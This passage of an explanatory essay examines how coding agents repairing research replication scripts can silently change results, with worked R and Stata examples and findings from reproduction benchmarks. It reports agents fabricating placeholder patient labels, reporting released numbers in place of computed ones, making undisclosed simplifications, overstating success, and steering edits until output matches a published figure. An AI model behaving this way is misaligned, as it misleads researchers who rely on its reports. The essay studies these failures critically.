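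Pruning would be especially risky for a package that has no tests. Suppose the survey file recorded the blank answer as −9, a common code for missing data, and the agent added a line to turn −9 into a missing value. The script still runs without that line, so if running to the end is the only check, pruning will delete it. The treated mean will then fall to (4 + 6 − 9 + 8) / 4 = 2.25, and the script will print −1.75. A self-audit is safer, particularly if the agent only lists the blocks it can't justify and a person decides what to remove.

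### Minimal edits to research code

All these benchmarks consist of general software, not statistical analyses, so they can't show how often agents over-edit a replication package or how often the extra edits change an estimate. They also rely on tests that describe what the program should do, but a statistical script may have no tests, and its main output may be a single number.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on that number. Suppose the survey script had a line that kept only answers of 3 or more:

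```r
d <- d[d$answer >= 3, ]
```

Every recorded answer is at least 3, so the script still prints 2. If an agent deletes the equals sign, the script also drops the person in the control group who answered 3. The control mean rises to 13 / 3, or about 4.33, and the script prints about 1.67. Zhu's planted errors included swaps like this between comparison signs and swaps between the mean and the median, both of which are easy to miss in a diff.

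A long edit can be harmless. An agent might add 30 lines at the end of the script to save the group means in a file and record which version of R it used. The script would still print 2. A reviewer could confirm this fairly quickly by checking that the new lines only read the script's variables. A necessity test based only on the printed number would mark all 30 lines as unneeded, even though they make the result easier to verify.

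An edit can also be minimal and wrong. Suppose the agent changes only the path and the call to `clean_answers()`, and uses the replacement that counts the missing answer as zero. With the old path restored, the script stops at the second line, and with the old function call restored, it stops at the third. Both changes are necessary for the script to run, so the edit has an NP of 1 when tested line by line, but the script prints the wrong result, 0.5.

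Reviewers still have good reason to want minimal edits. In Zhu's study, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When most of them found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess 95% of the time. Each change in a minimal edit also has a reason that anyone can test by undoing the change and seeing what fails. In the survey script, there are two changed lines to examine. Undoing those changes shows that the script needs some replacement for each line, but not that the agent chose the right one.

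## When an edit preserves what the code computes

An edited script has to compute what the original computed, and a small diff doesn't guarantee this. Even a two-line repair can make the survey script print 0.5 instead of 2. Programmers call an edit that meets this requirement semantics-preserving, because "semantics" means what code computes, as opposed to how its text looks.

### Inputs, outputs and tolerance

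An edit preserves semantics if the original and the edited script give the same specified results for the same specified inputs. With C for the original, C' for the edited script, I for the set of inputs and t for the largest difference that still counts as the same:

```
|C(i) - C'(i)| <= t    for every input i in I
```

The verdict depends on what goes into I, which output C stands for and how large t is.

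A reproduction usually has a single input, the deposited data. Suppose an agent changes a filter in the survey script from `d$answer >= 3` to `d$answer > 2`. Every answer in the file is a whole number, so both versions keep the same people and the edit preserves the result. The edit would not preserve the result in a later survey that allowed an answer of 2.5. General software must handle data nobody has seen yet, so its developers need the stricter standard that an edit preserves the result for every possible input.

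An edit can also preserve one output and change another. Xu and Yang compared regression coefficients with the published ones but did not compare standard errors, which measure how uncertain the coefficients are. An edit that changed only the standard errors would have passed their check.

The tolerance can't always be zero. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Xu and Yang round each coefficient to the number of decimals printed in the paper and then require an exact match. This usually works, but two nearly equal values can still fail to match, as when 0.12499 rounds to 0.12 and 0.12501 rounds to 0.13. Analyses that draw random numbers need a larger tolerance. Alizadeh and colleagues ran every package by hand three times before building their benchmark, and one result came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. No edit can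 preserve that result to two decimals, because it varied between runs of the original code.

The software environment belongs in the specification too. The repair with `as.numeric()` prints 2 in current versions of R. But before version 4.0, `read.csv()` stored a column containing text as categories, and `as.numeric()` converted each category to its position in a sorted list. The answers 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and "no answer" would become 1 to 6. The treated mean would then be (2 + 4 + 6 + 5) / 4 = 4.25, the control mean (1 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2, and the script would print 2.25. An agent that installed an old version of R to match the authors' setup could cause this error without editing another line.

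### What testing can show

No program can decide, for every pair of scripts, whether the two compute the same thing. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which covers every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, if one script prints 2 and another runs some program P and then prints 2, the scripts agree only if P eventually finishes. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

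The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that some edits preserve what the code computes. Renaming `m` to `group_means` everywhere in the survey script, for example, plainly doesn't affect its results. If the deposited data are the only input and the original and edited scripts both finish, a reviewer can also run both and compare the numbers.

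The practical way to check a wider range of inputs is differential testing: running both versions on many inputs and comparing the outputs. A single mismatch proves that the versions differ, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are equivalent, because an untested input might still produce different outputs.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, applied this method to refactorings, rewrites meant to improve code without changing what it does. They took 364 Python functions and short programs from three benchmarks and had six language models simplify each one and, separately, make it faster. They instructed the models to return the original if they could not change it safely. They then used a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs, to produce 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000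 for each short program. They classified a rewrite as non-equivalent if it mismatched the original on even one input.

Dristi and Dwyer found that 933 (26%) of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The rate was 19% for the best model, GPT-4o, and 35% for the worst, Codestral. Simplification was about as risky as optimisation, although it usually involves shallower changes.

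The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or about 22%. The benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed about the same share as the one with three, perhaps because many of its tests exercised the same parts of the code. If the other 2,605 rewrites all passed their tests, as they should have, about 7% of the passing rewrites were faulty.

These rates probably overstate the risk from a current agent making a repair. The models were small or are now old, each wrote its answer in one reply, and the task was to rewrite working code, whereas a repair should leave most of the code unchanged. But the gaps in the tests don't depend on the age of the models. Goel and colleagues found much the same with newer agents. Most of the agents' unneeded edits changed the code's behaviour, even though the tests passed without those edits.

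*DIFUZZI* (2026) is a tool meant to reduce the large amount of manual preparation that differential testing used to require. It needs no existing tests, and the paper suggests using it to validate automatic repairs. *DiffTestGen* (2026) instead uses a language model to write tests that target the changed code.

Testing with made-up data is much easier for a single replaced function than for a whole statistical script, because random data rarely resemble a real survey. If the old version of `surveyclean` still installs somewhere, the agent can pass the same made-up answers, such as "7", "no answer", an empty string, "−9" and "4,5", to both `clean_answers()` and its replacement. A replacement that counts missing answers as zero would fail on "no answer". The two functions might also return different results for "4,5", but that would not affect the reproduction because no such answer occurs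 in the deposited file.

### Code that has no output to preserve

All of these comparisons need an original that runs, but a script that needs repair usually doesn't. When `compare.R` stops at its second line, its output is an error message, and every successful repair changes that output.

For the part that no longer works, the edited code therefore has to be compared with the analysis the authors intended, as far as anyone can establish it. Where the remaining code is clear, it stands as written, including any mistakes.

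The best evidence is a run of the original with the old `surveyclean` installed and only the path corrected, because the agent then doesn't have to infer what the code computed. If that isn't possible, the agent may find the old package's source code or manual and read what `clean_answers()` did.

Other clues are weaker. The survey script calculates means with `na.rm = TRUE`, which has an effect only if some values are missing. This suggests that `clean_answers()` marked "no answer" as missing rather than as zero, but many R users add that setting out of habit. A comment such as "drop people who didn't answer" would support the same reading, as would a sentence in the paper reporting seven valid answers, since counting the blank as zero would make eight.

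An agent can use the paper to fill a gap in the code, but it shouldn't use the paper to override code that works. Xu and Yang describe a package (their Paper 6) whose code ran but produced some coefficients that differed from the published ones. They left it classified as partially reproducible. An agent that rewrote the model to fit the paper's description would have hidden the discrepancy that a reproduction is supposed to find.

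### Inference as an analytical judgement

A serious objection to this standard is that a reproduction should add nothing to the authors' analysis, but an agent that works out what they meant adds its own interpretation. Another competent analyst could read the same paper differently and get a different number. On this view, a repaired script is a small reanalysis, and reporting its output as the authors' result is misleading.

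Fixing the rules in advance makes edits consistent, but the rules still involve judgement about which data to analyse. Xu and Yang leave the calculations to fixed program code instead of the language model. Their code includes a rule for variable names that don't match the data. It looks for an exact match, then ignores capitalisation, then accepts a name that differs by up to two characters, and finally tries names that begin the same way. The rule matched `lcri_euac1_r` to `lcri_euc1_r`, and the difference looks like a typing error. But in a survey repeated over several years, `trust1` and `trust2` could be answers from different years, and because they differ by only one character, the same rule could substitute one for the other.

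One reply is that many repairs require no interpretation. If the package contains only one file named `answers.csv`, a script that loads `answers.csv` refers to that file. Other questions have factual answers that the agent can look up, such as what a function did in the version the authors used. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer without taking any view on statistics.

When two readings remain plausible, the agent can run both. If they give the same number, the choice doesn't affect the reproduction. Otherwise, the agent should report both numbers. For the survey script, these would be 2 if `clean_answers()` dropped missing answers and 0.5 if it counted them as zero.

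Human analysts have always had to make such choices too. That is a good reason to disclose them, but they are still analytical choices.

These replies cover most repairs, but some packages contain too little evidence for any inference. Xu and Yang stopped at several of these. Paper 4's package had code for a fuller model but not for the reduced model in the paper's main table. An agent could easily delete variables to get a reduced model, but that would be a new analysis. In Paper 15, the code printed a table from the appendix, and nothing showed which of its rows corresponded to the main table. Xu and Yang were right to leave both papers below fully reproducible.

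### Common edits classified

The same test determines whether the edits that agents make most often preserve what the code computes, assuming that the deposited data are the input and the published numbers are the output.

| Edit | Does it preserve the result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a path | Yes | The script reads the same data, unless the package holds several versions of the file |
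| Saving a figure | Almost always | The new line stores what the script already drew |
| Installing a package version | Yes, if it behaves like the authors' version | Other versions may have different defaults |
| Replacing a removed function | Only if the replacement treats every value in the data as the old function did | The script rarely records what the old function did |
| Renaming a column | Only if both names refer to the same variable | Similar names can belong to different variables |
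| Skipping a failing sub-script | Only for results that don't depend on it | Later scripts may use its data or settings |
| Changing a random seed | Not exactly | The script draws different random numbers, so the result moves within its usual run-to-run variation |
| Cutting iterations | No | The result becomes noisier, or the calculation stops before it has finished |
| Changing the treatment of missing values | No | Different people or values enter the analysis |

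Even an edit meant only to record output can change what the code computes. In Stata, `e(sample)` records which rows the latest regression used, and later commands can refer to it. Xu and Yang found that wrapping a failing command in `capture noisily`, which lets a script continue after an error, corrupted this record, so a later command could run on the wrong rows. They fixed this by disabling the failing command and, where necessary, rerunning the earlier regression that had set `e(sample)`.

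A seemingly harmless edit, such as removing a plot, can change what the code computes. If the plot used R's `jitter()` function, which moves overlapping points apart at random, deleting it changes every later random draw in the script.

Adding a seed to a script that never had one is a special case. The exact original number can't be reproduced anyway, because R starts its random number generator from a different point in each session. With the new seed, the script gives the same result on every run, and it is one the original could have produced. Adding the seed is reasonable as long as the agent doesn't try several and keep the one it likes.

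Agents have a reason to cut iterations, since some analyses take hours. But fewer iterations can make the results less accurate. A bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of resamples, so cutting them from 1,000 to 100 makes that error about 3.2 times as large. The damage can be worse for an algorithm that approaches its answer step by step, because it may stop far from the answer.

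Cutting the data has a similar effect. After reproducing a paper's estimates, Xu and Yang ran additional diagnostic tests with code that used a random sample of at most 100,000 rows. One of their datasets had 1.26 million rows. If the rows are independent, standard errors from the sample would be about 3.5 times as large as those from the full data. Xu and Yang fixed the seed, which made the sample repeatable but not equivalent to the full dataset. For a large analysis like this, an agent should report a timeout or label the shortened run as an approximation.

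### Ten repaired packages

Xu and Yang list ten political science papers whose packages failed because of the authors' packaging errors and describe how their workflow repaired each one. These errors are useful test cases because nobody planted them.

| Paper | Repair | Does it preserve the results? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 19 | Installed missing add-on commands for Stata | Yes, if the installed versions behave like the authors' |
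| 17 | Bypassed commands that format results for display | Yes for the coefficients, but not for the formatted tables |
| 18 and 20 | Set aside a broken script and ran the remaining analysis | Only for results that don't depend on that script |
| 21 | Repaired outdated loops and setup paths | Yes, if the new loops cover the same cases |
| 22 | Bypassed a script that needed a package for auxiliary output | Probably, for the main regressions |
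| 23 | Ran the remaining scripts directly because a sub-script was missing | Impossible to tell from the code alone |
| 24 | Corrected a column name that did not occur in the data | Only if it is the right column |
| 25 | Stabilised record-keeping code that crashed after each estimate | Yes for estimates that the code had already calculated |

Half of the repairs bypassed a step in the code. This is easy to defend in Paper 17, because the bypassed step was formatting, which comes after estimation. It is much harder to defend in Paper 23, because the missing sub-script might have drawn a graph or might have removed ineligible respondents before the main analysis. An agent can search the other scripts for datasets and variables that no surviving file creates, but this search would not detect a missing script that only deleted rows.

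The results provide better evidence. Xu and Yang classify a paper as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main regression tables matches, and they classify nine of the ten papers this way. (A footnote counts all ten, but their list marks Paper 25 as partial.) If the missing script in Paper 23 had removed respondents, the coefficients would almost certainly have changed. The match therefore supports the repair for the main regression tables, but not for figures, descriptive tables or anything else that Xu and Yang did not compare.

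In Paper 24, a full match is good evidence for the corrected name, because picking the wrong explanatory variable would normally change the coefficients. But some columns affect only the standard errors. Researchers often have clustered data, such as several voters from each town, and use a column of town names to adjust the standard errors for similarities within towns. If an agent correcting that column's name chose districts by mistake, every standard error could change without affecting any coefficient, and Xu and Yang's criterion would still classify the paper as fully reproducible.

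### Translating Stata into R

The same split between coefficients and standard errors appears when an agent translates a script into another language. Alizadeh's team told Codex to convert Stata scripts into R. Their list of failures includes three packages that stopped because the environment had no Stata. Codex returned no answer for 38.9% of the Stata tasks, compared with 9.6% of the R tasks. A translation that runs can still contain errors that are much harder to notice than these failures.

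Comparisons with missing values are one example. Suppose the survey team had used Stata and wanted the share of people who answered above 5:

```stata
generate high = answer > 5
```

Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so this line counts the treated person who left a blank as a high answer. The treated group's share is 3 out of 4, or 75%. In R, the same comparison gives a missing value for that person, and a mean that leaves out missing values gives 2 out of 3, or 67%. The Stata code probably contains a mistake, but a faithful translation has to reproduce the 75% it computes.

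Robust standard errors cause a subtler problem. Ordinary standard errors rest on the assumption that the data are equally scattered around the regression line everywhere. Robust ones drop that assumption and estimate the variance separately for each observation. There are several ways to do this, and the common ones differ in how they correct for small samples:

```
HC1:  u^2 * n / (n - k)
HC2:  u^2 / (1 - h)
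HC3:  u^2 / (1 - h)^2
```

Here u is the distance between an observation and the fitted line, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients. Leverage, h, is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for observations with unusual values of the explanatory variables. HC1 applies the same correction to every observation, while HC2 and HC3 increase the estimated variance most where leverage is high.

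None of these choices affects the coefficients, and the defaults differ between programs. According to Stata's manual entry *regress*, the option `vce(robust)` uses the n / (n − k) correction, which is HC1. In R, sandwich's `vcovHC()` defaults to HC3, according to its manual page, *Heteroscedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*. *Ordinary Least Squares with Robust Standard Errors* gives HC2 as the default for estimatr's `lm_robust()`, and *On Standard Errors* explains that fixest uses ordinary standard errors unless the user specifies another type. An agent could use any of these three packages to translate a Stata regression with `vce(robust)`, and none would match Stata's standard errors by default.

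The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Robust Standard Errors* has an example with five data points, one far from the rest. The slope is 5.24 by every method. The HC2 figures and the p-value for HC1 below come from applying the formulas to the same points.

| Method | Standard error | p-value | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.48 | 0.038 | fixest |
| HC1 | 1.43 | 0.035 | Stata's `vce(robust)` |
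| HC2 | 2.19 | 0.097 | estimatr |
| HC3 | 4.73 | 0.349 | sandwich |

The slope is significant at the usual 5% threshold in Stata but not with the defaults of two of the R packages. A five-point dataset is an extreme case. In a large dataset without unusual observations, leverage is close to zero and the robust methods nearly agree. The difference matters most for small samples and for p-values near the threshold.

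This could affect some questions in a benchmark such as Alizadeh's more than others. Of its 221 questions, 89 ask for a point estimate, which any of these methods would give correctly. Another 29 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an effect is significant at the 5% level, which a translation with the wrong default could answer incorrectly. The published results don't separate translation errors from other errors, so we can't tell how often this happened.

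The correction is simple once somebody notices the problem. The University of Virginia Library reproduced Stata's standard errors for a dataset of 74 cars by adding `type = "HC1"` in R, and estimatr has the setting `se_type = "stata"`. An agent might resist this change on statistical grounds, because sandwich uses HC3 on the recommendation of a simulation study. But a reproduction has to use the original method, even if HC3 may well be better for a new analysis.

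Anyone who has Stata can also test a translation directly by running the original script and comparing the outputs. Xu and Yang did this for their diagnostic tests and went ahead only if a new estimate in R matched the output of the original code. Codex had no Stata output to compare with, so it had to rely on its reading of the script.

### A changed default in R's random sampling

Sometimes a script's result changes even though nobody has edited the script. R 3.6.0 changed how `sample()` picks items at random, because the old method was noticeably uneven for large populations (R Project, 2019). A script that sets a seed and then calls `sample()` still runs in newer versions but selects different items.

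In *set.seed*, a mailing-list thread from January 2020, Adrian Dușa described coming across the difference when he moved to a new computer. With the seed 12, his old machine shuffled the first ten letters of the alphabet into an order beginning a, h, i, b, while the new one produced an order beginning b, g, c, f, even though both had R 3.6.2. A reply showed that the old method produces the first order, so the old machine was evidently still using it. R can carry this setting over from a saved session, so recording the version number alone may not be enough to repeat a result.

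The change also affects functions whose code stayed the same. In Murdoch (2019), *Change in normal random numbers*, a mailing-list thread, R developers explain that `rnorm()`, which draws from a normal distribution, now gives different numbers if the script has called `sample()` first. Both functions take random numbers from the same stream, and the new method leaves that stream at a different point.

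How much this matters depends on the analysis. A bootstrap with thousands of resamples should give nearly the same answer either way, but a script that analyses only 200 randomly chosen respondents could give a noticeably different one.

To restore the old behaviour, the agent can add one line before the script sets its seed:

```r
RNGversion("3.5.0")
```

The R Project's manual page *Random Number Generation* recommends the old method only for reproducing old results, which is the purpose here. Without this line, a script written for an earlier version of R still runs to the end, but it draws a different sample from the one originally analysed.

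## How a repair can change a result without an error

An agent's own edit can also change a result while the script runs normally. Suppose the agent repairs the survey script as follows. Lines that start with a minus sign are the authors', and lines that start with a plus sign are the agent's:

```diff
 library(surveyclean)
-d <- read.csv("C:/Users/author/Desktop/answers.csv")
-d$answer <- clean_answers(d$answer)
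+d <- read.csv("answers.csv")
+d$answer[d$answer == "no answer"] <- 0
+d$answer <- as.numeric(d$answer)
 m <- tapply(d$answer, d$group, mean, na.rm = TRUE)
 cat(m[["treated"]] - m[["control"]])
```

The agent has corrected the path and replaced `clean_answers()` with two lines that turn "no answer" into zero and then convert the text to numbers. The treated answers are now 4, 6, 0 and 8. They still add up to 18, but R divides by four people instead of three, so the treated mean falls from 6 to 4.5. The control mean is still 4, so the script prints 0.5 instead of 2.

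R stops with an error only when it can't carry out an instruction, such as adding a number to a word. Zero is an ordinary number, so every line runs. R also doesn't report that `na.rm = TRUE` has no missing values left to remove. The output, 0.5, is a plausible difference between two groups. The calculation now uses eight answers instead of seven, which would reveal the mistake, but the script doesn't print the count.

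With a correct repair that uses `as.numeric()` alone, R prints a warning that it has introduced missing values. The wrong repair, which puts zeros in their place, produces no warning, so an agent that tries to remove warnings could turn a correct repair into a wrong one.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports similar repairs. Four agents each tried to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, and a language model audited the runs. On one paper, an agent couldn't install a package, so it used a port (a version rewritten for another system). The auditor disqualified the port because the agent hadn't validated it. On another paper, the same agent rewrote the authors' scoring code because the original ran out of memory, but this time it checked the new version against the old one.

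### Other changes that cause no error

**Suppressed exceptions.** Programmers can specify what a script should do when a command fails, so that one bad value doesn't stop hours of work. An agent can use the same feature to get past an error or a warning:

```r
to_number <- function(x) tryCatch(as.numeric(x), warning = function(w) 0)
d$answer <- sapply(d$answer, to_number)
```

This code converts each answer separately and substitutes zero whenever the conversion gives a warning. The script prints 0.5 again, but the substitution also applies to problems the agent never saw, so an answer typed as "eight" would become zero.

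**Default values.** Suppose the authors weighted the responses, counting the treated person who answered 8 twice because the survey had reached too few people like them. The treated mean would be (4 + 6 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 6.5. If the file of weights is missing, an agent can get the script running by giving everyone a weight of 1, which lowers the mean to 6. Defaults can also come from the authors. Salunkhe's team found seven papers whose released model description or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that accepts the released setting runs a different experiment from the one the paper describes.

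**Dropped rows.** Suppose the treatment groups are in a separate file, and the script matches the two files by each person's ID. By default, R's `merge()` keeps only people who appear in both. If the person who answered 8 is "T4" in one file and "t4" in the other, R drops them without a warning, and the treated mean falls to (4 + 6) / 2 = 5. The authors may have avoided this with a function that put every ID in capitals. An agent might remove that function because it no longer works. If none of the IDs match, the script stops with an error, so a partial mismatch is harder to notice than a complete one. Stata's `merge` keeps unmatched people by default, so a word-for-word translation into R can also drop people whom the original analysis kept.

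A stale intermediate file can make correct code print a wrong result. Many scripts save cleaned data and skip the cleaning step if the saved file already exists. Suppose the agent's first attempt fills the blank with zero and saves the result as `cleaned.csv`. The agent then corrects the code and reruns the script, but the script loads the old file and skips the corrected lines. It still prints 0.5, and a reviewer who reads the diff will find no mistake.

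The authors' own files can have the opposite effect. If the package includes their `cleaned.csv`, the script may print 2 even though the agent's cleaning code is wrong or has never run. In nine of the 400 runs in *RECLAIM*, the agent reported a number that came with the release instead of computing one. In another 38 runs, it measured the wrong released file.

**Skipped steps.** An agent can also get past a failing line by deleting it. If the person who answered 8 had submitted the form twice, and the agent deleted the line that removes duplicates, the treated mean would rise to 6.5 and the script would print 2.5. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was reproducing work on PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, and couldn't download the pretrained version. The agent skipped the loading step and trained the model from scratch, which made the comparison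 with the original work meaningless.

When real data won't load, an agent may make up placeholder data. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes agents that analyse gene-activity data to find links with diseases. In a dataset on atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, one agent couldn't tell which samples came from patients, so it labelled a random 40% of them as patients. Any link between a gene and the disease in the resulting table is due to chance. The table still passed the system's check because the split between patients and others looked normal, and the system saved it as usable. The agent had also fixed the random seed, so a rerun would give the same false labels.

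This happened in only two datasets, and both times the agent noted that it had generated the clinical data "for testing purposes only". Anyone who read the notes could have caught the problem, but someone who used only the saved table would have missed it.

Yu's team report a substitution by an agent that affected the method instead of the data. When the text-generating part of a question-answering system failed, the agent replaced it with a lookup of exact matches. The scores were as expected, although the agent hadn't trained anything.

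### Faults in human-written scripts

Researchers made mistakes like these long before they had coding agents. In *Retraction*, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew three *Science* papers on proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. They had worked out the proteins' shapes from X-ray measurements, which come in pairs. The small difference within each pair helps show which of two mirror-image shapes is the real one. A home-made program had swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. The resulting maps were mirror images, and the structures built from them were wrong. With the same kind of fault, the survey script would subtract the treated mean from the control mean and print −2.

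The *Science* news report *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006) says that two papers in other journals also contained wrong structures. The program had run for years without raising an error. Chang traced the fault only after another group published a structure that conflicted with his. He told Gawrylewski, a reporter for *The Scientist*, that he hadn't questioned the program's output at the time. Another researcher told her that the wrong structures had caused a great deal of confusion over five years.

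In 2019, chemists reported a different problem, caused by a script. They were working out the structures of leptazolines, compounds from a cyanobacterium, by comparing measurements with calculated values. According to the review *The Chemistry, Biochemistry and Pharmacology of Marine Natural Products from Leptolyngbya*, the calculated values varied between Ubuntu, Windows and two versions of the Mac operating system. The script matched files by their position in a list, and operating systems can list the same files in different orders.

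This fault matters especially for agents because they often run packages in Linux containers, while many authors worked on Windows, as paths such as "C:/Users/" show. Moving a script like this one to a container could change its result even if the agent edited nothing.

### Repairs of planted faults

Shah and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents' repairs preserve results, because they checked each repair's output against the original study's. They sorted their 130 broken versions of five R studies into three groups by difficulty. Many versions had several faults.

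The agents OpenCode and Claude Code both used the language model Qwen3-Coder. The table also shows how that model did without an agent's tools, when it could see the paper and the supporting scripts.

| Hardest planted fault | Model without tools | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path, missing package or typo | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Outdated package, missing variable or small gap in the code | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
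| Missing function or block of analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

These figures don't show how often a repair silently changed a result, because Shah's team used a single label, "Not Reproduced", both for scripts that crashed and for scripts that ran but gave the wrong output. A failure rate of 18% could therefore be any mix of the two. The team left the analysis of runnable but incorrect repairs to future work.

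Between 4% and 31% of the agents' repairs failed, depending on the agent and the type of fault, so silent changes can't have been more common than that among the runs the team scored. But the scores don't seem to cover every run. In the middle row, 76.9% and 91.7% can't both be shares of the same number of cases unless there were at least 108, which would leave too few for the other rows. The two agents' rates must therefore be based on different numbers of cases, and the paper doesn't identify the missing ones.

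Wrong output was probably most common in the last group. In one example, the team replaced the body of an interpolation function with a command that stops with the message "Not implemented", and the agent had to rewrite the calculation with help from the paper. A badly rewritten function can easily run without an error, whereas a bad repair to a wrong path usually still fails.

It is also hard to generalise from five studies, however many broken versions the team made of each. All five ran in the team's version of R before anyone planted a fault. When a real package breaks because software has changed, the correct output may be unknown.

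### Failures in computational materials science

Other researchers have used real studies and examined the failures in more detail. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 85 claims from ten papers. A language model scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 53% of its runs, and the worst, Codex with GPT-5.4, in 23%.

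The scoring model also labelled what went wrong, and one run could have several labels. The table gives the share of all runs with each label for the best and worst combinations. The last column is an inference from the team's definitions, because the team didn't record whether each failure was visible.

| Failure | Example | Best | Worst | Visible without checking the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
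| Incomplete procedure | Skipping a required calculation | 47% | 66% | Only if the agent stops or reports it |
| Different method | Using the wrong units or data split | 19% | 20% | Usually not |
| Execution failure | Running out of memory or time | 14% | 16% | Usually |
| Overconfident assessment | Declaring success despite large errors | 9% | 7% | Only if someone compares the numbers |
| Circular reasoning | Copying values from the paper into the code | 7% | 6% | No |
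| Simplification | Cutting 3,000 rounds of training to 50 | 2% | 5% | Usually not |

Execution failures were much less common than incomplete procedures, the largest category, so most failures were not simple crashes. But incomplete procedures include both open and hidden failures. In one of the team's case studies, the agent correctly worked out that it lacked the input files for a simulation and gave up in under nine minutes. Nobody would mistake that for a reproduction, but an agent that skipped the same simulation and reported a number anyway could get the same label.

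The labels are also rough. When experts labelled 73 of the runs, their labels overlapped with the model's in 68.5% of cases, counting it as an overlap when neither gave a label. Huang's team therefore treat the percentages as general trends. The table also combines repairs of the authors' code with attempts to build a workflow from the paper alone, which were far less successful.

A silent change can even count as a success. One claim was that a model for predicting alloy structure was about 89% accurate on test samples within a certain temperature range. The agent loaded the right model and measured accuracy correctly, but it had to find the temperature column among 35 unlabelled ones and picked the wrong one. It then tried several ranges and kept the one that best matched the paper. Its answer of 88.94% was almost exactly the paper's figure but was for a different set of alloys, and the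 scoring model gave the run a 4.

### How often repairs change results

No published study appears to measure how often an agent's repair of real research code changes a result unnoticed. To measure this, researchers would need the original code's output, the output after the repair, and a record of whether the agent disclosed the change. The published number can't fully replace the original output, because the paper itself may be wrong. Several studies measure something related. In one of them, by Alizadeh, about a quarter of the answers Codex returned were wrong.

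Necula (2026) counted crashes and wrong answers separately in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions, three times each, with data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. When the model had only the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format, 65% of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. In another version of the test, it also had a description of the dataset and could repair a program up to twice after a failure. All 90 programs then ran, but 21 (23%) gave a wrong answer.

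The model repaired 20 programs, and all 20 then ran, but only 14 were right. The other 6 were silent errors, a rate of 30%, compared with 21% (15 of 70) for programs that ran the first time. With so few repairs, the difference is too small to mean much. Feedback about the failure didn't help much. When Necula sent the original request again after a failure, 13 of 15 programs ran and 10 were right.

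The model wrote these programs itself, so there was no original script whose result a repair could change. The definition of a wrong answer was also broad. Necula classified nine of the 21 errors as answers in the wrong form and six as answers in the wrong unit. In an earlier run, incomplete formatting instructions had lowered the measured success rate by 23 percentage points.

Salunkhe and colleagues audited agents' reports and confirmed only 73 of the 128 successful reproductions the agents claimed. One agent claimed 19 successes but had 27, while MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had only 10. Another 76 runs followed the method of the paper they were reproducing but missed the target number. Salunkhe's team can't tell how many of those misses were the agents' fault, because random seeds and hardware also affect the results and nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines.

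Yu and colleagues checked 30 machine-learning runs for undisclosed changes. In six, the agent altered the experiment without reporting it, for instance by training for fewer rounds. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 37%. Agents mostly made these changes to stay within memory and time limits, so the rate may be quite different for repairs of small statistical scripts.

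Research on general software suggests that repeating a repair is a poor way to catch such errors. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its patches failed. When Mehta gave the models code in which the bug had already been fixed, they edited it anyway in 60–90% of runs. These models are now older, and current ones may be better at leaving working code alone.

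Researchers could make the missing measurement with packages that still run with their original software. They could save the output from that environment, move the package to a current environment where it fails, and ask an agent to repair it without access to the saved output or the published numbers. They could then count how many repairs crash, match the saved output, differ from it with an explanation, or differ without one. They would also need to run the original several times to avoid mistaking random variation for a bad repair.

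## Edits steered by an expected result

The wrong repairs described so far were accidents. An agent that can see the published number may also make a wrong repair by trying several edits and keeping the one whose output is closest to that number.

Comparing a result with the paper will often reveal an accidental error, because such an error can move the result in any direction. But if an agent chooses an edit because its result matches the paper, that result will always pass the comparison, even if the edit is wrong.

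Suppose the survey paper reports a difference of 3 because of a typing error, while the authors' code gives 2. The agent has corrected the path and replaced `clean_answers()` properly, so its script prints 2. It sees the 3 in the paper, assumes that something is still broken and goes on editing. Comparing medians instead of means gives 6 − 4 = 2. Leaving out the lowest answer in each group gives 7 − 4.33, or about 2.67. Then the agent drops only the treated person who answered 4, who is in the first row of the file. The treated mean rises to (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, and the script prints 3. The final version has one extra line:

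```r
d <- d[-1, ]  # exclude inattentive respondent
```

The comment sounds reasonable, and the diff doesn't show the agent's two discarded attempts. If the test is whether the output matches the paper, the line even counts as necessary, because the script prints 2 without it. The reproduction should have exposed the typo but has confirmed it instead.

### Specification search

A specification is the full set of choices behind an estimate, such as which people to include, how to measure each variable and how to calculate the standard errors. In a specification search, an analyst runs many specifications and picks one based on its result. When the aim is a statistically significant result, researchers call this p-hacking.

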